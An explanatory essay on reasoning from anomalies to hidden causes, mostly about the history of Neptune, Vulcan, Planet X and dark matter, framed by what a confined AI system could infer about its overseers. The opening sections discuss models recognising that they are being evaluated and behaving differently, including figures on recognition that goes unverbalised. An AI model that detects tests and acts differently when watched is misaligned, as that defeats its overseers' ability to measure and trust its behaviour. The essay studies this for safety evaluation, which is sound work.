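# Inferring hidden structure from anomalies: what a confined system could learn about the world outside it

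## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet must be. He had inferred its position from the motion of Uranus, which kept straying from its calculated path. People have learned of many things from small mismatches between what they measured and what they expected. Philosophers call this abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.

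Could a system do the same for a world that nobody had told it about? Suppose it receives only a narrow stream of data, selected by someone else. Could it infer from irregularities in that stream that there is a world outside, that somebody there is sending the data, and what the senders are like? Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* puts humanity in that position. People who test AI models now have a practical reason to care about the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can recognise a test, explains in its introduction that a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently, in which case the test no longer measures what the model does in ordinary use.

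### The vocabulary

An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things, properties and variables that a reasoner's hypotheses can mention. Suppose a householder has an electricity meter and a list of appliances with their wattages. The householder's ontology contains appliances and wattages but not damp walls that carry current into the ground, so none of the householder's hypotheses will involve damp walls. In philosophy, where the word comes from, ontology is the study of what exists. Computer scientists use the word in a more modest sense. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, defines it as a set of "representational primitives" for modelling some domain, typically classes, attributes and relationships. An earlier paper, *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, states that for AI systems, "what 'exists' is that which can be represented".

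One evening the householder switches everything on and expects the meter to show 1,200 watts. It shows 1,290, although it is accurate to within 10 watts. This reading is an *anomaly*, an observation that differs from what the accepted theory predicts by more than the known measurement error. A reading of 1,205 would not be an anomaly, because the difference is within the meter's error. The *residual* is what remains after subtracting everything the theory accounts for, which in this case is 90 watts. Whatever produces the residual is *hidden structure*, which affects the data but is not directly observed.

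Nobody can see a residual without doing the subtraction. If the householder forgets the water heater, the gap is about a thousand watts, which hides the ninety watts. For this reason, the philosopher George Smith calls systematic residuals "second-order phenomena" in *Closing the Loop*, a study of three centuries of research on gravity. The residual in the motion of Uranus had grown to about 120 seconds of arc by the mid-1840s (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than that, so their effects would have masked the pattern if astronomers had not removed them first.

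The other terms describe the reasoner's situation. A *confined system*, which many writers call "boxed", is a reasoner that can receive inputs and act only through channels other people have chosen. A chess program that receives and returns moves is a simple example. A confined system's *overseers* are the people or systems that build, watch, test or train it. For the chess program, they include the programmers and the script that feeds it positions overnight. A *leak* is any regularity in the system's inputs that depends on the outside world, whether or not anyone intended it. If the program's human opponents take longer to move in the evening, the timing of their moves is a leak.

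A leak, as defined here, need not be a fault. Somebody outside picked the positions that the chess program practises on, so those positions are a leak. Almost any confined system has leaks in this sense. The open question is how much of the outside a reasoner could recover from them.

### New individuals, new kinds, new laws

The householder's ninety watts could come from a forgotten freezer in the cellar, which would be a *new individual*, another thing of a familiar sort. They could come from current seeping through a damp wall, which would be a *new kind* of thing, since nothing on the list resembles it. Or the list could be complete and the householder could need a *new law* for combining wattages, which do not simply add if the water heater warms the kitchen and makes the fridge work harder.

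History has examples of all three grades. Neptune was a new individual, and X-rays were a new kind. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed in 1895 that a coated screen glowed whenever a nearby cathode-ray tube discharged. Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, writes that the finding shocked physicists, who had unknowingly been producing the radiation with their own equipment. Explaining a residual of 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's motion required a new law, Einstein's theory of gravity in place of Newton's.

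The grade depends as much on the reasoner as on the thing. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that a discovery has two parts, finding *that* something exists and finding *what* it is, and that these can come in either order. Schindler's earlier *Scientific Discovery* (2015) illustrates both orders. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, so they had the concept before the detection. By 1958 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff had found long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism on the floor of the eastern Pacific, but geologists had no concept that explained the whole pattern. Their models dealt only with the stronger stripes and ignored the weaker ones. A hypothesis that accounted for both came only in 1963. It proposed that new sea floor forms continually along the ocean ridges and records each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field.

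Finding new individuals is therefore poor evidence of an ability to find new laws. Someone looking for another planet holds the theory of gravity fixed and uses it to convert the residual into a mass and a position, so the search covers only a few numbers. To find a new law, they would have to doubt the theory used to calculate the residual, and they would have no ready-made space of numbers to search.

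Observing an anomaly also doesn't reveal its grade. Smith lists thirteen possible sources of a mismatch between calculated and observed orbits. Most are mundane, such as bad data, biased instruments, calculation errors and imprecise masses. Among the sources on the theoretical side, "forces not taken into account" comes second to last and "gravitation theory wrong" comes last. Le Verrier correctly attributed Uranus's residual to an unseen planet, but he explained Mercury's the same way, and no such planet exists.

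A psychology experiment that Kuhn liked gives some idea of how strongly familiar categories influence what people see. In 1949 Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman flashed playing cards at 28 people, some of the cards with the wrong colour, such as a red spade. As Schindler reports it, people needed 28 milliseconds to identify a normal card and 114 for a trick one, and a tenth of them still failed after a full second. All but one mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once. The trick cards were only mildly novel, since everybody already knew the colour red and the suit of spades. Kuhn drew the analogy between identifying these cards and doing science, but it is a loose one.

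Replacing an ontology also creates a problem that adding to it does not. Adding a freezer to the list leaves the other entries unchanged. But an agent's goals may refer to things in its old ontology, and de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that those goals may no longer be well defined once that ontology is replaced.

### Noticing, locating, classifying, using

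Imagine a program that sorts numbers. It receives a batch, sorts it, sends it back and waits for the next. It has a counter that ticks once a second, but nothing in it represents days, weeks or people. The batches arrive more slowly on weekends.

The program might *notice* that something is missing from its model. If batches arrived at a constant rate with some random scatter, so many long waits in a row would almost never happen. It might then *locate* the disturbance by finding where and when it enters. Sorting takes as long as before and the numbers look the same, so the delay arises upstream of the input channel. The delay recurs every 604,800 ticks and lasts 172,800.

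It is harder to *say what sort of thing* is responsible. The senders could be living creatures that rest two days in seven, machines with a maintenance schedule, or something sending at a steady rate over a line that other traffic clogs on those two days. The delays fit all of these equally well. More data might help. For example, a slow day midweek that was in fact a public holiday would count against a fixed schedule, but it would count in favour of holidays only if the program could include holidays among its hypotheses.

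Finally, the program might *use* the regularity by delaying its memory clean-up until the slow stretch. For this it needs two waiting times and a period, none of which represents a sender. Training could have tuned these numbers gradually without the program ever comparing a prediction with an observation, so it need not have noticed anything. Someone who saw only the well-timed clean-ups might easily conclude that the program knows about weekends.

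Engineers who diagnose faults in machinery make similar divisions. *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* gives three stages: detecting a fault, isolating its class and location, and identifying its type, magnitude and cause. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), includes the kind of fault in isolation. Engineers don't need to be strict about where classification goes because their diagnostic models link symptoms to a predefined list of faults, which the sorting program doesn't have.

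The four achievements also came separately, and not in a neat order, in a real case that Smith describes at length. In the early 1870s Simon Newcomb noticed that the Moon was departing from the best available tables. In 1919 Ernest Brown published a theory of the Moon's motion with more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity, plus one with no theoretical basis. He called it the "Great Empirical term" and included it because the calculations did not match the observations without it. Astronomers were therefore using the regularity without knowing whether its source lay in the Moon or in the Earth. Harold Spencer Jones settled that in 1939 by comparing the Moon with Mercury and the Sun. An unknown force acting on the Moon would not produce the same fluctuation in the other two. But if the Earth's rotation were uneven, every clock based on it would be off, and all three bodies would seem to speed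 up and slow down together, each in proportion to its own apparent speed. They did, which located the source in the Earth, and geophysicists then spent decades on why the rotation fluctuates.

A neural network can stop at the using stage and still perform very well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None made physical sense, and three did not include distance. The network had learned the regularity in the planets' motion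 but not the law of gravity that produces it, or at least it did not use that law when given a new task, which is what this method measures.

Such networks can avoid that failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead of thousands of separate bins, added noise during training, and let it look back only at the immediate past. With those changes it learned to represent Newtonian forces, but when it could look far back it fitted ellipses instead. Humans who knew the answer chose these settings, and a confined system could not count on such help.

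### Naive and informed systems

A *naive* confined system, such as the sorting program, has no data about its makers' world. A more capable example would be an agent that grows up inside a simulated world, as *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes for its tests, provided that the builders kept knowledge of their own world out of the simulation. The simulation's physics, rounding errors and scenery would still depend on the people who wrote it, so the agent would be naive but still exposed to leaks.

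An *informed* system is one that, like a language model, has been trained on an enormous amount of human text. It already has the concepts "human", "laboratory" and "test", and has probably seen descriptions of language models being tested in laboratories. Overseers, which would be a new kind of thing to a naive system, are at most new individuals of a familiar kind to an informed one. It still has to work out whether it has overseers now, and which particular people or programs they are.

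A language model may not need anomalies to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a classification in which a model may recognise a test by deducing from the context that someone is probing its abilities, or by remembering a published benchmark from its training data. Remembering a benchmark does not involve inferring hidden structure, so evidence that language models can spot tests is a poor guide to what naive systems could do.

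Even in informed systems, one of these achievements can occur without the others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with the later Opus 4.6. The rate at which the models identified an evaluation when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which they brought it up unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that recognition had fallen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a result from Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently.

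### What famous discoveries can and cannot show

The historical cases show that people can infer unseen things from residuals, provided the theory is precise enough for a small misfit to stand out and someone has already subtracted the larger effects. Smith adds a requirement he calls robustness, which is that the proposed source must make some further checkable difference beyond the residual that prompted the proposal. Neptune met this requirement easily because astronomers could look for it with a telescope. A confined system might have no comparable instrument. Its best substitute would be to check one feature of its input against another, such as timing against content, but the same people might handle both.

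People tend to overestimate how often such inference succeeds because they remember the successes. As an invented example, suppose scientists investigate a hundred residuals. Ninety turn out to be instrument faults or calculation errors, six are never explained, and four lead to discoveries. If textbooks describe only the four discoveries and one instructive failure, a reader who counts the stories will estimate a success rate of four in five, when it was four in a hundred. The real record also suggests that successes are rare. Smith notes that, leaving aside planets around other stars, Neptune is still the only planet anyone has discovered from a residual.

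A fairer sample would be a list that somebody wrote before knowing how the cases would end. In 1895 Newcomb listed four residuals in the motions of the inner planets that seemed too large to be errors. The one in the turning of Mercury's orbit led to the new law. Newcomb's figure for Mars proved to be far too large. The Venus residual, three times its probable error, disappeared when Raynor Duncombe recalculated the planet's motion in the 1950s. Before then, the physicist Harold Jeffreys had criticized general relativity for failing to explain it. The fourth, a drift in the shape of Mercury's orbit, was only twice its probable error. Four cases are far too few to give a rate, and they come from what was then the most exact science.

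## A missing body or a wrong law: Neptune, Vulcan and Planet X

When a planet strays from its calculated path, astronomers subtract the effects of all known causes from its observed motion and attribute the remainder to whatever causes are left. The astronomer John Herschel described this method in 1830, and John Stuart Mill called it the method of residues in 1843.

The residual is r = O − C, where O is the planet's observed position and C is the calculated one. Calculating C requires a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, values for their masses and orbits, and a law of gravity. A mistake in any of these will produce a residual, even if the observations and arithmetic are perfect. Between 1846 and 1993, astronomers traced one famous residual to each kind of mistake. Neptune was missing from the list of bodies, Mercury's motion required a new law of gravity, and the residuals attributed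 to Planet X came from slightly wrong values.

### Neptune

When Alexis Bouvard prepared his 1821 tables of Uranus's motion, he could not find an orbit that fitted both the observations made since the planet's discovery in 1781 and older ones by astronomers who had taken it for a star. He suspected that the old observations were wrong, but the planet soon strayed from his new tables too. It was half a minute of arc out by 1832, as Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo note in *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited* (2024), and about two minutes by the mid-1840s. In *The Uranus Problem*, Whitmore (2026) recalculated the motion from modern data, left Neptune out, and got errors spanning 131 seconds of arc. The effects of Jupiter and Saturn, which astronomers had to subtract first, can exceed a degree, or 3,600 seconds.

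*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the explanations proposed at the time for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. A comet might have struck Uranus, but that would have changed its orbit only once, and the errors kept changing. A thin medium might have been slowing the planet down, or it might have had a massive moon, but neither idea fitted the data. The remaining explanations were that the law of gravity failed at great distances or that another planet was pulling on Uranus.

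Urbain Le Verrier first checked how the residual had been calculated. He recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, reworked the old observations, and selected 262 newer ones. The residual shrank but was still much too large to be observational error. He refused to consider a change in the law of gravity until everything else had failed. His reason, quoted in Laskar (2017), *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, was that people had blamed the law before, and closer examination had always proved them wrong.

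Le Verrier then had to work backwards from the disturbance to the body causing it. Krajnović describes a modern treatment in which this problem has seven unknowns. Three concern the new planet: its period, its mass, and the date on which Uranus overtook it. The other four describe the orbit Uranus would follow without the new planet. Nobody knew that orbit, because every observed position of Uranus was already affected by Neptune's pull.

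The last point matters more than it may seem to. With u and n for the angular speeds of Uranus and Neptune, and t for the time since Uranus overtook Neptune in 1822, Krajnović's fit to the residual in seconds of arc is

−550 sin(2(u − n)t) + 505 sin(ut) + smaller terms.

The first wave is Neptune's direct effect. The second comes from the difference between Uranus's undisturbed orbit and the orbit astronomers had fitted to it. Neptune takes almost twice as long as Uranus to circle the Sun, so n is about half of u, and 2(u − n) is about equal to u. The two waves have nearly the same period and opposite signs, and in the early 1800s they almost cancelled. Astronomers had unknowingly absorbed most of Neptune's effect into the fitted orbit and saw only the remainder, which was 50 to 100 seconds of arc.

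To make the problem solvable, Le Verrier assumed that the planet moved in the same plane as the Earth's orbit. He also started with a distance from the Sun twice that of Uranus, which he took from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theoretical basis that happened to fit the known planets. In June 1846 he put the planet at a longitude of about 325 degrees, give or take ten. By the end of August he had a full orbit, which reduced the errors in Uranus's predicted position to a few seconds of arc. He wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. Galle received the letter on the 23rd, and that night he and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found the planet within a degree of the predicted place.

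The table compares Neptune with the predictions of Le Verrier and of John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician who had worked on the same problem. Distances are in astronomical units (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, which has an eccentricity of zero. The positions and orbits come from Krajnović and the masses from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), a review of the case for a ninth planet.

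| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude on the night of discovery | 325°58′ | 328°41′ | 326°57′ |
| Distance from the Sun at discovery (AU) | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Only the longitude is close. Le Verrier had put the average distance between 35.04 and 37.90 AU, and the true value lies well outside those limits. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce concluded in 1847 that Neptune was not the planet the calculations had predicted and that Galle had found it by a "happy accident". According to Kent's *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (2011), the claim dismayed some American scientists, and Harvard's president asked Peirce to suppress the announcement, but others applauded him for defending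 American astronomy.

Peirce was right about the orbit, but the direction came out correctly for a good reason. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in about 1822. Before then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forward, and afterwards it was behind and pulled Uranus back. The date of that reversal shows when the two planets were in line, and it hardly depends on Neptune's mass or distance.

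Errors in mass and distance, however, can offset each other. Laskar notes that the main disturbance is proportional to the planet's mass divided by the cube of its distance. Le Verrier's orbit was 1.2 times the size of Neptune's, and 1.2 cubed is about 1.7, so a planet there would need roughly 1.7 times Neptune's mass to have the same effect. Le Verrier's planet had 2.1 times Neptune's mass. The rule is crude, but the two errors clearly offset each other. Le Verrier gave this explanation himself in 1848, and added that an error in direction could not be offset in this way.

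The date helped too, because the observations happened to cover the years around 1822, when Neptune's pull on Uranus was strongest. Le Verrier's elongated orbit came closest to Neptune's real one in that part of the sky. In *Legacy and Refinements* (2026), Whitmore estimates from the orbital periods alone that the predicted planet would have been 26 degrees from the real one after fifty years, although a fuller simulation separates them more slowly. Someone who first looked in 1896 would probably have found nothing at the predicted spot.

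Peirce later worked out Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon Triton and accepted that the planet accounted for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions.

Adams now gets less credit for predicting Neptune than he once did. In the traditional story, he had the answer in 1845 and the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, ignored it. In 1999 a missing file of Greenwich letters turned up in Chile among the possessions of an astronomer who had just died, and historians re-examined the British claim. Krajnović reports that the date on Adams's famous note is vague and in a different handwriting from the rest. The longitude in the table comes from that note. Adams's other predictions ranged over some 20 degrees and misdirected a search at Cambridge, and he published nothing until after the discovery. Krajnović credits Le Verrier with the prediction. Kent is more reserved and describes the revised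 story as an attempt to claim sole priority for Le Verrier.

### Vulcan

In 1859 Le Verrier announced a residual in Mercury's motion. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, and it was moving 38 seconds of arc per century faster than the pull of the other planets could explain. Observers had been timing Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun since the seventeenth century, and when Le Verrier added the 38 seconds, his calculations matched all of those passages to within a second of arc.

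The American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882. In his later numbers, which Smith reproduces, the perihelion moves 5,599 seconds per century as seen from the Earth. A slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for all but 575 of those. The pull of the other planets accounts for 532 of the remaining 575, which leaves 43, with an uncertainty of about 2.

Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus. He considered whether Venus might be a tenth heavier than assumed. This would have removed the residual, but it would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis relative to its orbit more than observations allowed. He therefore proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit. Nobody had seen such a planet cross the Sun, which troubled him, and he suggested that there might instead be a swarm of bodies too small to notice.

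That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say that he had watched a small dark disc cross the Sun nine months earlier. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced, questioned him, inspected his instruments, and reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. The planet was soon named Vulcan. Later searches failed to find it, but Le Verrier still believed in it when he died in 1877. During the total eclipse of 1878, two experienced American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported strange objects near the Sun, but they had most likely seen ordinary stars.

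By then others had proposed different solutions, and in 1895 Newcomb examined the main ones and rejected them. Several would have disturbed the other inner planets too much. A flattened Sun would have explained Mercury's motion, but the flattening would have been large enough to measure, and nobody had detected any. Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that the law of gravity itself should be changed. In Newton's theory gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Hall replaced the exponent 2 with 2.00000016. Newcomb used this correction in his tables, but in 1903 Ernest Brown showed that the Moon's motion was incompatible with so large a change.

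Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's anomaly in November 1915. In it, an orbit turns even when no other planet disturbs it, by an angle of 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) on each circuit, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun and e the orbit's eccentricity. For Mercury this is about a tenth of a second of arc per orbit, or 43 seconds over the 415 orbits it completes in a century. The formula contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit Mercury, though he had used Mercury to judge an earlier version of his theory, which gave only 18 seconds.

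The other planets separate Hall's change from Einstein's. These are the extra motions of the perihelion, in seconds of arc per century, from Smith's tables:

| | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's exponent, as Newcomb applied it | 43.4 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| General relativity | 43.0 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 1.35 |
| Later measurements | 43.1 | 8.65 | 3.85 | 1.36 |

Hall fitted his correction to Mercury, and it is far too large for every other planet. Nobody could have known this in 1915, because the measurements for Venus and the Earth were too rough to decide the matter. For Mars, Newcomb's observations gave an excess of 9 seconds of arc, which was closer to Hall's value than to Einstein's correct one. Einstein noticed the mismatch and left it to the astronomers.

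### Planet X and Planet Nine

After Neptune's discovery, the observed motions of the outer planets still differed slightly from predictions. Percival Lowell, an American who had built his own observatory in Arizona, calculated that another planet was responsible and called it Planet X. He searched for it until his death in 1916. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, working at the same observatory, found Pluto close to one of Lowell's predicted positions.

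Pluto is far too light to be the planet Lowell predicted, although its discovery seemed to repeat Neptune's. Its mass is about one 450th of the Earth's, whereas Lowell had predicted a planet several times heavier than the Earth. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo simulated the solar system with and without Pluto and its large moon Charon, and found that the pair shifts Neptune by only a few thousandths of a second of arc over a full 165-year orbit. By their estimate, a body at 77 AU would need a mass of about 13 Earths to disturb Neptune as visibly as Neptune had disturbed Uranus. According to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*, Brown re-examined Lowell's data soon after the discovery and showed that no correct prediction could have come from them, so Pluto was near the predicted place by chance.

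The residuals remained after Pluto was ruled out as their cause, and some astronomers kept looking for a tenth planet. In 1989 the Voyager 2 spacecraft flew past Neptune, and its path gave a more accurate value for Neptune's mass, about half a per cent different from the old one. In 1993 Myles Standish of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory recalculated the motion of Uranus with the new mass and a readjusted orbit, and the anomalies disappeared. Neptune's direct effect on Uranus is about 550 seconds of arc, so an error of half a per cent in Neptune's mass leaves a discrepancy of nearly three seconds, which varies smoothly, much as a real planet's effect would. Standish concluded that people had been trying to extract more from the old telescope observations than their accuracy allowed.

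Astronomers are again discussing a ninth planet, for a different reason. In 2016 Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown argued that the orbits of several icy bodies far beyond Neptune point in similar directions, and that a planet several times heavier than the Earth keeps them aligned. No telescope had found it by the end of 2025. A search of images from the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii, published in 2024, together with earlier searches, ruled out 78% of the planet's likely positions. In 2025 astronomers announced another two distant bodies, whose orbits don't fit the alignment.

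The same three kinds of explanation are possible here. There may be an unseen planet or, as Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo mention, a small black hole. The alignment may be an artefact of where telescopes have looked, which would be an error in the inputs. In 2023 two physicists proposed that a modified law of gravity would align the orbits without any planet. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, should find many more of these distant bodies and may find the planet, if it exists. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* uses the gap between Le Verrier's predicted orbit and Neptune's actual orbit as the "gold standard" for this kind of prediction, so even a successful prediction could get the mass wrong by a factor of two.

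### Could anyone have told them apart?

Astronomers could have seen some of the difference in advance. The residual that led to Neptune was dozens of times larger than the errors of good observations, and Mercury's was about twenty times its uncertainty. The later residuals in Uranus's orbit, which led to Planet X, were close to the limit of what the instruments could measure, so a cautious astronomer in 1905 had reason to think bad inputs were the likelier explanation. But the size of a residual doesn't show whether the cause is a missing body or a wrong law.

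The shape of the residual is more informative. Uranus's errors rose, fell, almost vanished and rose again, and the timing of these changes indicated Neptune's direction. Mercury's residual was a steady drift described by a single number, 38 seconds per century. Many combinations of mass and distance would produce that drift, and it gave no information about where on its orbit the responsible body was. Le Verrier could tell Galle where to point a telescope to find Neptune, but he could only ask people to keep watching the Sun for Vulcan. This should have made him less confident in Vulcan, although it did not show that the law was wrong.

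Airy tried a better test in 1845, when he asked Adams whether the proposed planet also explained the errors in Uranus's distance from the Sun, which Airy had measured separately. This gave him a second prediction that he could check without a telescope. According to MacTutor, he meant the question as a test between a new planet and a failure of Newton's law. Adams did not reply. Airy put the same question to Le Verrier the following June, and Le Verrier's immediate answer persuaded him that a search was worthwhile.

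The same sort of check counted against Vulcan. Any extra matter proposed near the Sun should either have been visible or have had effects on other planets, and nobody observed either. By 1903, after Newcomb's review and Brown's work on the Moon, no plausible Newtonian explanation remained, and an astronomer could reasonably have suspected that Newton's theory was wrong. But that conclusion came by elimination and gave no hint of what should replace the theory. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that the Moon and two comets also had unexplained motions, and that nothing at the time marked Mercury's as the important one.

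Le Verrier's preference for a planet was also sensible given the record of Newton's theory. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut could derive only half of the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit from the theory, and he proposed adding a term to the law of gravity. He then found the missing half by carrying his calculation further. The motions of Jupiter and Saturn had also seemed to contradict the theory until Pierre-Simon Laplace explained them in 1785. After the further success of Neptune, astronomers had good reason to expect Newton's theory to hold again, but this time it was wrong.

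### Smith's loop

In a paper on what he called provisos, the philosopher Carl Hempel identified a logical difficulty in testing a theory by its predictions. To predict where Uranus will be, an astronomer has to assume that no forces act on it except the ones in the calculation. This assumption is the proviso, and it is not part of Newton's theory. If the prediction fails, the theory may be false or there may be another force, so the failure alone cannot refute the theory. It is also hard to say whether a successful prediction supports the theory or the claim that the list of forces is complete.

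Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, had drawn a more sweeping conclusion early in the twentieth century. Because every measurement has limited precision, other laws will always fit the same data equally well. A physicist may choose among them, but Duhem thought the grounds for choosing were weaker than those for preferring truth to error. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The events of 1915 seem to support his view, since for two centuries a theory nobody had thought of would have fitted all the evidence for Newton's.

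Smith accepts Hempel's point and builds on it. In his view, astronomers who compared their calculations with the sky were not mainly testing Newton's law. They took the law as given and asked what other forces were at work. The research went round a loop:

1. Calculate the motions as they would be if the law were exact and the known details were the only ones that mattered.
2. Compare the result with observation, and look for a discrepancy with a definite pattern.
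3. Find a physical source for the discrepancy, and check that this source also makes some other difference that nobody has yet looked for.
4. Add the source, with all its effects, to the calculation and start again. A smaller discrepancy will usually appear.

Smith argues that this procedure is a severe test of the law, though it may look circular because it assumes the law at every step. If Newton's law were only a convenient curve drawn through the data, there would be no reason for the leftover errors to match real objects. Sooner or later, astronomers would meet a discrepancy and find no source for it that passed the third step. Each round also makes the next one harder to pass, because a new source must be compatible with all the earlier ones. For example, the fluctuation in the Earth's rotation showed up only after Brown had subtracted his 1,400 gravitational terms. If many of those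 terms had been wrong, the pattern would not have been visible.

Neptune passed the third step more than once, because it was visible and also caused small disturbances in Saturn's motion that nobody had noticed before. Vulcan never passed it, and Smith considers this repeated failure the only kind of evidence that could have counted against Newton's theory.

Neptune is an unusual example, because most anomalies come from known facts whose importance nobody had realised. Laplace's explanation of the motions of Jupiter and Saturn is more typical. The two planets line up about every twenty years, and each time Saturn has moved roughly two-thirds of the way around its orbit. Because the orbits are slightly elongated and point in different directions, the planets' pulls on each other before and after each alignment don't quite cancel. The imbalance builds up for about 450 years and then reverses,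 shifting Saturn by up to a degree. Astronomers since Ptolemy had known the shapes and directions of these orbits fairly well before Laplace discovered that they had this effect.

Smith's answer to Duhem rests on what happened after 1915. Einstein had required his theory to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and steady. The 532 seconds that other planets contribute to Mercury's motion therefore did not change, and the remaining 43 could count as evidence for the new theory even though Newton's theory was needed to calculate them. Neptune still disturbs Uranus, and the long cycle of Jupiter and Saturn has the same cause as before. All the details that astronomers had identified in this way still held, along with the differences they make. Newton's law turned out to be an approximation, and in Smith's view the details are the most secure knowledge from the research.

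Smith's argument is convincing up to a point, but he concedes a lot to Duhem. Newton's law fitted the observations extremely well without being exactly true, and the loop did not indicate what the better theory would be. After the theory changed, physicists kept their knowledge of which things exist and what effects they have. Smith also limits his claim to research on gravity, where theory was precise, disturbances were small and observers could usually find a second place to look.

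His own example of the Earth's interior shows what happens when there is no second place. From Newton's time, physicists used the planet's shape and the strength of gravity at its surface to try to work out how density varies inside it. Many different arrangements fit those data equally well, and in 1948 Georg Kreisel proved that such measurements can never determine which one is right. The solution came from earthquake waves, which travel through the interior and carry a different kind of information. A confined system whose inputs all resembled measurements of surface gravity could not tell which explanation was right, however well it reasoned.

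### Dark matter or modified gravity

Astronomers face the same choice today with galaxies. A star moving in a circle of radius r around a mass M should have a speed v given by v² = GM/r. The outer parts of a galaxy add little visible matter to M, so the speed should fall as r increases. Vera Rubin and others found in the 1970s that it stays roughly constant instead. Either galaxies contain a lot of unseen matter, or the law is wrong at those distances.

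Most physicists favour unseen matter, which they call dark matter. The main alternative is modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. He suggested that gravity departs from Newton's law when it is very weak, below an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Under MOND, the true acceleration in this range is the square root of the product of a₀ and the Newtonian acceleration. Substituting this into the equation for a circular orbit gives v⁴ = GMa₀. The radius drops out, so the orbital speed v doesn't change with distance and depends only on the visible mass M.

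With that single constant, MOND predicts the rotation of many galaxies very well. Dark matter is more flexible, because theorists can put it wherever a galaxy's rotation seems to require it, much as Le Verrier could with his invisible swarm of small bodies. By Smith's standard, though, dark matter has the stronger case, because it also explains observations other than galaxy rotation. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters of galaxies have passed through each other. Most of their ordinary matter is hot gas, which collided and fell behind, but the bending of light shows that most of the mass stayed with the galaxies. Dark matter also explains the pattern of ripples in the radiation left over from the early universe. MOND still needs some unseen mass in clusters of galaxies, and its simplest form doesn't explain the ripples.

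All of this evidence is gravitational, and decades of searching have not detected dark matter in any other way. In December 2025 the LUX-ZEPLIN team, which runs a detector deep underground in South Dakota, again reported no sign of dark matter particles. The detector is now sensitive enough to pick up neutrinos from the Sun, whose signal future searches will have to subtract. The result rules out some candidate particles but does little to support MOND, because dark matter could be made of something such detectors cannot register.

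The most direct test of the law may come from pairs of stars that orbit each other at very large distances. Their mutual gravity is weak enough for MOND and Newton's law to predict different motions, and they should contain hardly any dark matter. Kyu-Hyun Chae used positions and speeds from the Gaia space telescope and reported in 2023 that widely separated pairs move faster than Newton's law allows, by about the amount MOND predicts. Indranil Banik and colleagues analysed similar data and found no departure from Newton. Much of the disagreement is about how many pairs have a third star that is too faint or too close to its partner to see. A third star would also make a pair appear to move too fast.

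## Inferring a new kind of thing: argon, the neutrino and the gene

Le Verrier already knew what a planet was when he proposed Neptune and Vulcan, so he only had to say where each one might be. Other scientists have responded to an anomaly by proposing a kind of thing that nobody had considered.

### Schurz's kinds of abduction

In *Patterns of Abduction* (2008), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls some such inferences selective and others creative. Selective abductions "choose the best candidate among a given multitude of possible explanations", and creative ones "introduce new theoretical models or theories" (quoted in Pfister, *Towards a theory of abduction based on conditionals*, 2022). A doctor who decides between measles and scarlet fever makes a selective abduction. Whoever first suggested that something alive and too small to see passes from one sick child to the next made a creative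 one.

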